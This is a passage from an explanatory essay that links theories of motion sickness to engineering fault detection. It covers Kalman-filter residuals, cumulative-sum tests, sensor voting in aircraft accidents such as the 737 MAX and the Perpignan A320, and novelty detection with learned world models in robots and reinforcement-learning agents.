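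This immunity supports the conflict theory only weakly, since overstimulation would explain it too. The theory also did not predict it, because a person without inner ears could still experience conflict between vision and body sense. Oman allows for the immunity by giving those conflicts small weights in his model. His account of film sickness also lacks neural support so far. If a moving scene creates a conflict in the inner-ear signals, the neurons that respond to unexpected motion should react, but Oman and Cullen report that moving stripes did not activate these neurons in monkeys.

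The connection from these neurons to nausea had also not been established by 2014. Other researchers had traced pathways from the brain's balance centers to areas involved in nausea and vomiting, but in paralyzed animals without a cerebellum. These animals could not move on their own, so the experiments could not show whether the cells at the start of the pathway were the ones that cancel expected motion.

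An experiment from September 2026 gives more direct evidence about the cause. In *The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound*, Wan, Cao and colleagues spun male mice at a force of 5 g for 40 seconds a day over ten days. Mice cannot vomit, so the researchers measured other reactions. The spun mice ate less, their body temperature fell, and from about the sixth day they briefly ran in circles after each spin.

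One group of eight mice heard three seconds of soft noise just before the spinning started and again just before it stopped. A second group heard the same noise at random moments during the spin, and a third heard only the room's background noise. On days 6 to 10, the mice that got the warning circled less than those without added noise, and on day 10 they ate more than either of the other groups. The randomly timed noise did not help, so the benefit did not come from sound alone. The benefit disappeared on day 11, when the experimenters left out the warning. The warning made no clear difference to symptoms in the first five days, or to body temperature on day 10.

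Wan and colleagues also found that a type of neuron in one of the brainstem's balance centers drives these reactions. When they activated the neurons with light, mice that had not been spun began to circle. When they destroyed the neurons, spinning caused fewer symptoms and the mice ate more. The warning sound suppressed the same neurons through an inhibitory pathway from the amygdala, a region involved in learning what to expect from a signal.

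These results show that activity in balance neurons can cause sickness-like behavior and that a learned warning can reduce it. They are less clear about whether sensory conflict is involved. The noise signaled when the motion would start and stop, but not how it would feel. The amygdala might turn down the response to any motion, without the brain comparing expected signals with actual ones. Circling is also an uncertain measure of nausea.

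### The postural alternative

*Motion sickness diagnostic criteria*, a consensus document from the Bárány Society, an international body for balance research, states that no theory of motion sickness is universally accepted. The main rival to the conflict theory comes from Riccio and Stoffregen, psychologists who dismissed conflict as an unproven abstraction. Their 1991 paper, *An Ecological Theory of Motion Sickness and Postural Instability*, proposed that animals become sick in situations where they have not learned to keep their posture stable. On this view, a ship's deck makes newcomers sick because they do not yet know how to stand on it.

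Stoffregen also objects that nobody could prove the conflict theory wrong. Scientific American's *Finding Balance* reports his argument that the senses always provide different information, and that researchers cannot determine which of the conflicting senses a person's brain treats as mistaken. This objection is strong against Reason and Brand's table, since anyone who looks for a mismatch in a sickening situation will probably find one. It is weaker against the observer equations, which define the conflict as a number without identifying a mistaken sense and make predictions that can fail, as Kotian and colleagues found. Cullen's recordings also partly answer the charge that conflict is only an abstraction, because they show neurons that respond mainly when motion is unexpected.

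There is also evidence for the postural theory. *Self-induced motion sickness in unperturbed stance* (1998) found that reports of sickness went together with changes in how people swayed. Bonnet and colleagues (2008) measured sway in people under passive restraint and found that it tended to grow over time in those who later became sick and to stay the same in those who did not. The theory also gives a simple reason why lying down or supporting the head helps.

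Oman's model also predicts unusual sway before sickness, because the conflict signal corrects posture immediately but causes nausea only after it has accumulated, so the order of events does not settle the matter. Partly restraining people to limit their sway does not reliably prevent sickness. The most serious problem for the postural theory is that people without working inner ears are immune to motion sickness. They have more trouble balancing than other people, especially in the dark, so if instability caused motion sickness, they should be among the most susceptible.

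### The poison hypothesis

Neither theory explains why the result should be vomiting, which doesn't help a passenger keep their balance. In 1977 Treisman proposed an evolutionary reason. To control the eyes and head, the brain must keep the directions given by vision, the inner ear and body sense aligned. Some poisons upset this alignment by disturbing the senses or the control of movement. An animal that vomits when the alignment repeatedly breaks down may get rid of a poison before absorbing all of it. Ships and cars upset the alignment in a similar way, so on this account motion sickness is a by-product of a defense against poison.

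Several facts fit this explanation. Motion makes many species vomit although this appears to do them no good, which suggests that the response comes with some other benefit. Alcohol is a poison that affects the inner ear directly, and Reason and Brand listed it among the causes of conflict between the canals and otoliths. Nausea also teaches animals to avoid whatever they have just eaten, which is useful after a poisonous meal but makes little sense when motion caused the nausea.

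But these facts also fit other explanations. Golding (2006) discusses the possibility that motion sickness is a side effect of reflexes that link the inner ear to the control of blood pressure. LaValle (2020), in *Poison hypotheses*, mentions a suggestion that nausea kept primates away from unstable, swaying branches.

Oman reviewed the evolutionary proposals in 2012. He considered them testable and Treisman's plausible, but found the supporting evidence equivocal and some other evidence contradictory. He suggested that the brainstem system that detects unexpected motion and the one that expels poisons share some wiring but normally work independently. Natural disturbances of balance are brief, but long passive journeys, which began with boats only about 150 to 200 generations ago, keep the conflict neurons active for far longer. In his account, the signal then spreads to the system that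 expels poison. The response to drugs fits this partial separation. According to Oman and Cullen, scopolamine works well against motion sickness but poorly against other kinds of nausea, while drugs that block a particular type of serotonin receptor show the opposite pattern.

If Treisman is right, nausea evolved as a response to sensory mismatch, although the danger it evolved to protect against was not motion. In Oman's account, nausea from motion is a fault in the wiring, not an alarm. The difference matters for the analogy with machines because only Treisman's account gives any reason to think that natural selection tuned the threshold and the delay to be useful.

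### Nausea as an alarm

Whatever its origin, nausea can be judged the way engineers judge alarms. They count false alarms (warnings when nothing is wrong) and misses (faults that bring no warning), and they measure the detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the warning.

When someone gets sick in a cinema, in a car or on a ferry, the nausea is a false alarm if it is meant to detect poison, but correct if it is meant to detect unfamiliar combinations of signals, which are usually harmless. Similarly, when the delivery robot drives well over paving that its world model predicts badly, the residual is a false alarm if it is meant to detect driving problems, but correct if it is meant to detect unfamiliar conditions.

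The delay is long by engineering standards, and it varies with the motion. Irmak, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Validating models of sensory conflict and perception for motion sickness prediction*, note that straight-line acceleration can cause sickness in minutes, while turning combined with rolling leads to vomiting much sooner. A delay of several minutes might be acceptable for a poison that is still in the stomach, but it would be too long for a vehicle. With the 6.9-minute delay of the simplified example, a robot slipping at 0.6 metres per second would travel about 250 metres before the warning.

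Shortening the time constant reduces the delay but makes brief disturbances count for more. If the time constant in the example were 10 seconds instead of 10 minutes, a steady conflict of 1 would cross the threshold in 6.9 seconds, but the one-minute burst that previously caused no alarm would cross it too. Unlike a passenger, whose time constant is set by the brain, an engineer can choose one that suits the machine.

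### When a pilot feels level

Misses are the most serious weakness, and aviation provides the clearest examples. Spatial disorientation, a pilot's failure to correctly sense the aircraft's position or motion relative to the Earth, can happen without any sense of conflict. For example, an aircraft in cloud may settle into a smooth, steady turn with a 15-degree bank. After about half a minute, the semicircular canals no longer signal the turn, and the combined force through the cabin floor is only 3.5% stronger than normal weight. A pilot who believes the aircraft is level expects almost exactly these signals, so c is close to zero even though the pilot's estimate is wrong by 15 degrees.

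Acceleration can mislead in a similar way. When an aircraft in level flight accelerates at 2 m/s², the combined force on the pilot tilts backward by about 12 degrees, as it would if the nose had risen by that angle. Without a view outside, the pilot may feel a steep climb and push the nose down. This is the somatogravic illusion, and it is especially dangerous when a crew abandons a landing and applies high power close to the ground.

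In *Disoriented* (2020), Werfelman describes a study by Newman and Rupert of 94 accidents and incidents from 1980 to 2015 that involved spatial disorientation in transport and commuter aircraft. The pilot flying did not recognize the disorientation in 64 of them and did in 15, so about four in five pilots in the classifiable cases were unaware of it. The other 15 reports contained too little information to tell. Seventy-one of the events were fatal accidents, which killed more than 3,000 people.

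*Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents* (Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, covers general aviation in the United States, meaning civil flying other than airline and similar commercial services. Between 2003 and 2021, investigators linked spatial disorientation to 367 fatal accidents in fixed-wing aircraft, which killed 741 people. These made up 7.4% of all fatal general aviation accidents, down from 15.6% in the early 1970s, but the share rose from 4.3% in 2003 to 12.8% in 2021. Of the 367 accidents, 281 happened in conditions that required pilots to fly by instruments.

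Of the general aviation accidents that investigators linked to disorientation, 94% were fatal, compared with 19% of general aviation accidents overall. Pilots who recover in time do not appear in accident records, so the 94% does not measure the risk of dying in an episode of disorientation. The figures also do not show whether the pilots felt sick. The absence of nausea is an inference from the model, in which a matching input produces no conflict to accumulate. Even with some conflict, the aircraft may hit the ground long before nausea begins.

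Pilots in cloud therefore rely on instruments that measure the aircraft's attitude, speed and height independently of the pilot's senses. A disagreement between the instruments and the pilot's sense of direction can reveal an error that the senses alone cannot. This works only if the pilot looks at the instruments and trusts them. Hattrup's *Spatial Disorientation* describes two weather-related accidents in which the aircraft carried the necessary equipment and the pilots held instrument ratings, though their current skill was uncertain. Instruments can also fail. Newman and Rupert found that a failure of the primary flight data was the most common scenario, occurring in 18 of their 94 events.

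## Checking residuals when the model is known

A pilot in cloud may notice that the instruments contradict the feeling of flying level, but cannot calculate how much disagreement would be normal. Engineers who know the equations that govern a machine can calculate this, and so can test whether a residual is too large to be noise. The calculation resembles Oman's observer, except that the model comes from physics rather than a brain's experience.

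### How large a residual should be

The standard tool is the Kalman filter, whose method of weighting noisy signals Oman borrowed. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement and also how far the measurement is likely to fall from that prediction. For a single sensor, the calculation is

r = y − ŷ

V = P + R

d = r²/V

Here y is the measurement, ŷ is the prediction, and r is the residual, which engineers also call the innovation. P is the variance of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. Their sum, V, is the variance the residual should have when nothing is wrong. The quantity d is the normalized innovation squared, which Allred and Clark used to measure conflict in their model of motion sickness.

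Suppose a vehicle's filter predicts a speed of 10.0 metres per second. The standard deviation is 0.18 for the prediction and 0.24 for the sensor noise, so the residual has variance V = 0.18² + 0.24² = 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the sensor reads 10.9, the residual is 0.9, or 3 standard deviations, and d, the squared residual divided by V, is 9. If the errors follow a normal distribution, d follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 9 in 0.27% of checks, or about once in 370. The chi-square test raises an alarm when d passes a limit chosen according to how rarely d would exceed it under this distribution. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses this test to find faulty robots in a team.

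With several sensors, V becomes a table of variances and correlations, and d measures how unusual the whole set of residuals is. Suppose two sensors measure the same speed and most of the uncertainty lies in the prediction. An error in the prediction shifts both residuals the same way, so they normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of, for example, 0.8. If both residuals are 2 standard deviations too high, d is 4.4. If one is 2 standard deviations too high and the other is 2 too low, d is 40, because a wrong prediction could not easily produce that pattern. For two sensors, the limit that gives one false alarm in 370 checks is 11.8, so only the second case triggers an alarm.

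Engineers can also check whether V is realistic. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that calculating d does not require the machine's true state, which is usually unknown outside a simulator. Over many checks, the average of d should equal the number of sensors. A higher average suggests that the filter underestimates its uncertainty.

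This check can mislead when the filter discards measurements with large residuals, as *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) explains. If a filter with one sensor rejects measurements whose residuals exceed 2 standard deviations, the remaining values of d average about 0.77 even when V is correct. An engineer who expected 1 would wrongly conclude that V is too large.

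### The cost of checking often

A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, noise alone sets off a false alarm about once in 370 checks, or about 97 times an hour. An operator would soon stop looking at the alarms and could easily miss a rare real fault.

Raising the limit to 5 standard deviations reduces false alarms to about one every two days, but small faults then take much longer to detect. If a fault shifts the residual by 1 standard deviation, the average wait for an alarm is 4.4 seconds with the lower limit and about 53 minutes with the higher one.

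Another option is to require several large residuals in a row. The robot-team system labels a robot suspect after a set number of consecutive triggers and faulty after a larger number. The delivery robot's rule similarly requires two seconds beyond the limit. If the noise is independent from one check to the next, requiring two residuals in a row beyond 3 standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one every four hours. The shift of 1 standard deviation then takes more than three minutes to detect on average.

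### Adding up small residuals

Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, stress that an abrupt change need not be large, and that the main problem in most applications is detecting small changes. They give the example of an aircraft's navigation system, which calculates position by adding up measured motion, so a slight sensor fault grows into a serious position error. A speed error of 0.1 metres per second becomes a position error of 360 metres after an hour.

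A long run of slightly high residuals is strong evidence of a fault even if none of them passes a limit. The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, collects this evidence:

g = max(0, g + z − k)

Here z is the latest residual in standard deviations. Each check adds z to the running total g, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and raises an alarm if g exceeds a limit h. With no fault, z averages zero, so subtracting k keeps bringing the total back down. The total is not allowed to fall below zero, because a long period without faults would otherwise make it so negative that a later fault would take longer to detect. A second total, which uses −z, detects residuals that are too low.

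This test can detect the slip that the delivery robot's original rule would miss, a lasting residual of −0.15 metres per second. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, z is −1.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, the second total grows by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 at each check and exceeds h at the sixth check, after 0.6 seconds. Adding k to the total's average gain per check gives an estimate of the shift's size, here 0.5 + 6/6 = 1.5 standard deviations.

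*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives an example with simulated noise. After seven measurements, the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the next eight measurements falls outside the 3-sigma limits (3 standard deviations either side of the normal average), but the cumulative sum raises an alarm at the fifth.

The best allowance, k, is half the shift the engineer wants to detect. With this allowance, no other test with the same false alarm rate detects that shift sooner on average, according to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*. Engineers commonly choose k = 0.5, which suits a shift of 1 standard deviation.

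Page measured performance by the average run length, which is the average number of checks before an alarm. This average should be high when nothing is wrong and low after a fault, and *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) stresses that both figures are needed. The textbook chapter gives these run lengths for tests for shifts in both directions.

| Shift in standard deviations | Single check, limit of 3 | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Leaky average |
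|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of 1 standard deviation about four times as fast as the single check, with fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for a large shift, so engineers often run both tests.

At ten checks a second, a run length of 465 still means a false alarm every 47 seconds. A higher h solves this at little cost. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by Siegmund for the run length L of a single total:

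L ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²)

Here Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. With no shift, Δ is negative and the exponential term dominates, so L grows exponentially with h. After a shift of 1 standard deviation, Δ is positive and the exponential term almost vanishes, so L grows only linearly with h. Using two totals doubles the false alarms, which halves the run length without a fault. Raising h from 5 to 10 therefore extends the time between false alarms from 47 seconds to about two hours, while the detection delay rises only from 1 second to 2. At h = 15, they are about 12 days and 3 seconds. The longest intervals depend on how often extreme noise occurs, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that the noise is normal and independent.

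The leaky average in the table works much like the leaky accumulation in Oman's symptom pathway. At each check it moves one fifth of the way toward the latest residual. This leak removes a share of the total, whereas the cumulative sum subtracts a fixed amount. Without noise, a steady residual of 0.9 standard deviations would bring the leaky average to 0.9, just under its alarm limit of 0.98, while the cumulative sum would grow by 0.4 per check until it passed its limit. In practice, noise soon pushes the leaky average over its limit, so the two tests have similar delays.

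Both tests keep the sign of the residual, so neither would detect a residual that alternated between +1.5 and −1.5 from one check to the next. Adding up d instead of z would detect this fault, just as Oman's pathway, which ignores the sign, responds to a rolling ship.

Nausea returns quickly in a traveller who has only just recovered, and engineers sometimes deliberately give a fault detector the same property. After stopping a machine to repair it, they can restart the cumulative sum at half the alarm threshold (h/2) in case the repair failed. In the textbook's figures, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while the average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 checks to 430.

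### Finding which part is wrong

Engineers distinguish detection, finding that something is wrong, from isolation, finding which part is wrong. Two sensors that measure the same quantity allow only detection. If the delivery robot's wheel counters and camera give different speeds, either could be misleading. If the robot also had a radar that measured speed over the ground, each fault would produce a different pattern of disagreement.

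| What is wrong | Wheels and camera | Wheels and radar | Camera and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wheels slip | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Mud covers the lens | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| The radar fails | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

With three channels, the robot can ignore the one that disagrees with the other two. It can't tell from this alone what caused the disagreement, since a broken wheel counter could produce the same pattern as wheel slip.

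Satellite navigation follows the same logic with more channels. A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its three position coordinates and its clock error. According to *Air Navigation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a faulty satellite signal. Aircraft receivers therefore check the signals themselves, a process called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. They need five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty satellite.

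Any four signals fit some position, even if one is wrong, so the receiver needs extra satellites to detect an error. A fifth signal can fail to fit that position, which reveals the error. But any four of the five will fit some position, so the receiver cannot identify the faulty satellite. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and test the remaining five. Only the set without the faulty satellite should fit. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) says only that this "may be possible", because some arrangements of satellites make errors harder to tell apart.

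The receiver gives one message when it finds an inconsistency and another when it has too few satellites to check for one. The robot-team system makes a similar distinction by suspending new fault alarms when the filter's uncertainty is too large. Without this distinction, an operator could mistake an absence of alarms for evidence that nothing is wrong.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without a cross-check. The aircraft has two vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An automatic function called MCAS pushes the nose down when this angle is too high, but it originally used only one vane at a time. The FAA (2020) found that wrong data from a single vane had activated MCAS in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight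 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash.

The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that someone had miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The aircraft's electronics can detect a broken circuit, but a miscalibrated or bent vane still sends a normal electrical signal. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data.

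Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing based this threshold on the sensors' tolerances and the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. The disagreement does not show which vane is wrong, so the software uses neither. If a circuit breaks, the software can identify the failed vane, and MCAS continues with the other. Turning MCAS off is workable when the software cannot isolate the fault, because the aircraft can still fly and land safely without MCAS.

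The new software also takes the middle of three values, but the third is its own previous output, not a reading from a third sensor, so it adds no new information about the angle. This step smooths a signal that swings back and forth, but it cannot identify a vane with a constant error.

A known equation can sometimes take the place of a third sensor, which engineers call analytical redundancy. In still air with the wings level, an aircraft's angle of attack is roughly the angle of its nose above the horizon minus its climb angle. If the nose is 5 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 2 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 3 degrees. If one angle-of-attack vane reads 3 degrees and the other reads 20, the first is more likely to be correct. The calculation's accuracy depends on the other instruments and the wind, so the allowed difference between the calculated and measured angles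 needs to account for both.

### Why engineers can trust the test

The test's reliability depends first on the equations. The laws of motion are the same on wet leaves as on dry paving, whereas a learned predictor may be accurate only in conditions like those it was trained on. But engineers still have to measure quantities such as mass and friction, and they can leave things out of the equations. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) shows that a time delay and an imperfect model can make the average residual nonzero, which breaks an assumption of the chi-square test. If a car is accelerating at 2 metres per second each second and its speed reading arrives half a second late, the reading is 1 metre per second too low even though the sensor works perfectly. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, that error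 is large enough to trigger an alarm.

The noise figures must also be right, and engineers obtain them by calibrating each sensor under known conditions. In the speed example, an engineer who believes the standard deviation is 0.3 sets the limit at 0.9. If the true figure is 0.45, the limit is only 2 standard deviations, and false alarms rise from 97 an hour to about 1,600. Overestimating the noise sets the limit too high and hides real faults.

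A vote also requires sensors that fail independently. If each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, two sensors will fail together on about 3 flights in 100 million. But if a single cause, such as ice, disables two of them on one flight in a million, double failures are more than 30 times as common.

This happened on an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in 2008. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, water entered at least two of the three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft, probably without masking the sensors properly. Three days later the water froze in flight, and two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both normal for cruising. The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its automatic protection against stalling. The frozen vanes could not register the rising angle, so the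 protection never activated. The third sensor triggered a stall warning, but the crew lost control and all seven people aboard died. The investigators also cited the crew's lack of training for such checks.

In 2014, two angle-of-attack vanes froze on an Airbus A321 and activated its stall protection during a climb. The crew regained control, according to *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a safety directive from the European aviation regulator, EASA. The security firm Pen Test Partners explains that the two stuck sensors agreed with each other, so the vote among the three sensors discarded the only correct reading. When sensors share a fault, voting can therefore be worse than not voting, because it removes the evidence that something is wrong.

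### Faults that leave the residual unchanged

Some faults have no effect on the residual, so no choice of limit will detect them. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that, in a linear system, a fault adds a term to the residual that would have occurred without it:

r = r₀ + Gθ

Here r₀ is the residual of the healthy machine, θ is the size of the fault, and G determines how strongly the fault shows in the residual. G depends on the commands the machine has recently received. For example, a worn brake has no effect on a vehicle's speed until someone brakes, so G is zero until then, however bad the wear. Engineers can choose commands that make G larger, such as a brief test of the brakes, but the test interrupts normal driving.

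The filter's own corrections can hide a fault as well. Suppose a vehicle has a single speed sensor, and its model allows the speed to change freely. If the sensor starts reading 1 metre per second too high, the measurements look the same as if the vehicle had sped up. The first residual is 1. If the filter corrects half the difference at each step, the next residuals are 0.5 and 0.25, and soon the residual is back to normal while the estimated speed is 1 metre per second too high. The fault can therefore trigger an alarm only in the first few checks.

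Comparing channels also fails to reveal an error they all share. Two vanes that both read 3 degrees too high will agree. Someone broadcasting false satellite signals can make them all fit the same wrong position. The FAA's pilot manual warns that integrity monitoring is only partially effective against such interference, and that air traffic control may be the only means of noticing that an aircraft is not where its instruments show it to be.

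## Using a learned world model as the predictor

When the equations a Kalman filter needs are unknown, a trained world model can make the predictions instead. Much of the work on this uses Dreamer, in which an agent learns a world model from experience and then practises its task in situations the model predicts.

### Surprise in a Dreamer world model

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) mainly used DreamerV2. Its network keeps a running summary of the past, h, which it updates at every step from the agent's last action and the previous state. It also compresses the current camera image, x, into a latent state, z, made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Training determines what these variables represent, so they need not match anything a person would name.

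The network estimates z twice. It makes a forecast from h alone, then an updated estimate from h and the new image together. Both are probability distributions, so the network can't simply subtract one from the other. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln(P(z)/Q(z))

Here P is the updated estimate and Q is the forecast. The formula takes the logarithm of P(z)/Q(z) for each possible value of z, then averages these logarithms, weighted by P(z). The result is the model's surprise. It is zero if the image leaves the forecast unchanged, and large if the image points to something the forecast gave a very low probability. Training reduces this surprise on ordinary experience, so it should be small in familiar conditions.

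Suppose the delivery robot's latent state had only one variable, whether the wheels grip or slip. The model gives grip a probability of 95% based on its history. An image taken on wet leaves lowers that probability to 20%, so the surprise is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05), or 1.91. On dry paving, the image raises the probability to 98%, and the surprise is 0.01.

In terms of Oman's equations, this surprise is closer to the correction Kc than to the conflict c, because it measures how far the new input moves the estimate. An image can therefore differ greatly from the forecast and still cause little surprise if the network has learned to discard the difference. This keeps passing shadows from causing surprise, but it also hides any discarded detail that turns out to matter.

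Pixel error has the opposite weakness, because it counts every pixel equally. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a slight dimming that changes each pixel by one brightness level gives an average error of 1. A small obstacle that changes 20 pixels by 200 levels gives an average of only 0.4. Zollicoffer and colleagues built a pixel-based detector for comparison, which turns the forecast and the updated estimate back into images and averages the difference between them. They had to set its alarm limit by hand, and the limits ranged from 0.5 in two Atari games to 7 for a simulated walking robot.

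### A limit without hand tuning

KL divergence does not come with a standard table of limits like the one for the chi-square test. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead derive a limit from the world model by replacing its history with a blank one, h₀. They treat conditions as normal as long as

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

The left side is the surprise. On the right, the first term compares the updated estimate with a guess made without history or image, and the second compares it with an estimate made from the image alone. Their difference measures how much the image alone improves on the guess. In familiar conditions, the history already predicts most of what the image shows, so the surprise is smaller than this improvement. After a change, predictions from the history are wrong and the surprise rises. The right side often falls, because the model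 is worse at interpreting an unfamiliar image.

These illustrative figures extend the example of the robot.

| | Dry paving | Wet leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of grip from history alone | 95% | 95% |
| From history and image | 98% | 20% |
| From image alone | 90% | 30% |
| From neither | 50% | 50% |
| Surprise | 0.01 | 1.91 |
| Limit | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Alarm | No | Yes |

If the image alone gives a worse estimate than the blind guess, the limit is negative. Surprise can never be negative, so the alarm goes off immediately.

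The inequality works only after the model has learned to use its history. Early in training, the forecasts are poor and the detector flags everything. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can fail without any change in the environment. They describe the inequality as a useful approximation, not a guarantee.

### Tests in games and simulated robots

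Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the limit using novelties, which are sudden, lasting changes the agent did not meet in training. They first trained agents in normal versions of MiniGrid (a small grid world with keys and doors), four Atari games, and the DeepMind Control Suite (which simulates simple robots). They then changed the environment without retraining the agent and recorded 300 episodes for each change. All the agents, including those controlling robots, worked from images.

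The main baseline was an earlier detector by Danesh and Fern, which applies Page's cumulative sum test to the prediction errors of an ensemble of five networks. Each cell in the table gives the average detection delay in steps, followed by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal step higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

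| Change | Latent surprise | Pixel error | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: movement controls reversed | ≤0.01; 0.99 | 0.1; 0.96 | 2.3; 0.89 |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 2.3; ≥0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| Quadruped: much longer shins | 1.3; 0.90 | 1.3; 0.83 | 12.7; 0.88 |
| Quadruped: much stiffer joint damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |
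| Cart and pole: much stiffer joint damping | 25.0; 0.77 | 94.5; 0.45 | 1.7; 0.52 |

Abrupt, visible changes often triggered an alarm within a step or two. In Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the latent detector responded on the same step that the cars vanished. A change in how a body moves could take dozens of steps to detect, or be missed altogether. Damping, for example, makes joints resist movement, and a camera can record it only through its effect on the motion. All three methods scored near or below chance on the quadruped's damping, so the images may have contained little evidence of it.

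The delays mean little without the false alarm rates. Latent surprise gave false alarms on at most 1% of steps in every normal environment. The ensemble's false alarm rate averaged 27.5% in the DeepMind Control Suite and 30.8% in Atari, and reached 68% in the cart-and-pole task. A detector that raised alarms at random on 68% of steps would usually raise one within a step or two of any change, so the ensemble's delay of 1.7 steps there is not evidence that it detected the change. The same reasoning applies to latent surprise on the quadruped, because random alarms on 1% of steps would take about 100 steps to arrive, close to the average delays of 90 and 113 steps for the two levels of damping.

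A false-alarm rate of even 1% may be too high for a working machine, since ten checks a second would average one false alarm every ten seconds. The reported figure is an upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the policy's uncertainty about what to do was only weakly related to the world model's surprise, so it was a poor substitute for measuring that surprise directly. A policy can remain confident in conditions that its world model predicts badly, as the delivery robot's might on wet leaves.

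The detector's performance also depends on the kind of world model. With a transformer-based model, the average delays in Freeway rose to between 2.8 and 13.4 steps. The detector can also flag an unfamiliar view when the world hasn't changed. In one test, it flagged the back of a door that the trained agent had never needed to look at.

### Comparing forecasts with sensor readings

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, compared predicted and actual sensor readings instead of latent states. At each moment, DreamerV3, the third version of the method, forecasts the next 16 steps. After those steps have passed, the monitor calculates

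e = (1/16) Σ |x̂ − x|

Here x̂ is a predicted reading and x is the actual one at the same step. The monitor also averages over the different readings. A longer forecast gives small errors time to grow, but the full comparison is available only 16 steps later. The forecast also includes the actions the policy is likely to choose, so part of the error can come from the agent acting differently than the model predicted.

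In one simulation, a two-legged walker moved normally for 500 steps before the experimenters raised gravity by 50%. It dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up. The error, which had stayed at or below about 2, rose with each fall. Some readings hardly changed, including the forward position of the right foot.

In another experiment, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. At step 480 the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint, so that the same command turned it further. The average prediction error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and the elbow's rotational speed showed the largest mismatch, which pointed to the faulty joint. But the error had already peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally, so a fixed limit low enough to detect the fault would also have stopped the arm during that pickup.

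They also tested a real 600-gram quadcopter flying around the corners of a one-metre square. When someone hit it with a broomstick, the error rose to a clear peak, then fell back to its earlier level as the aircraft regained its balance. Even before the blow, the errors were larger and more variable than in simulation, because the model had learned from a simulator that did not match the aircraft exactly. For example, the vertical speed lagged behind its forecast throughout the flight, probably because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly.

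Domberg and Schildbach could not distinguish some changes from noise in the average error, although individual readings often showed a difference. If an agent has 30 readings and a fault raises the error in one of them by 3, the average rises by only 0.1. Monitoring each reading separately would reveal such a fault, but would also create more chances for a false alarm. Domberg and Schildbach also caution that a prediction error alone does not show that the agent is in danger.

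### Detecting failures in robots and cars

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several newer monitors that compare predicted and observed changes while a robot works. Their results differ widely, even between methods that use the same world model.

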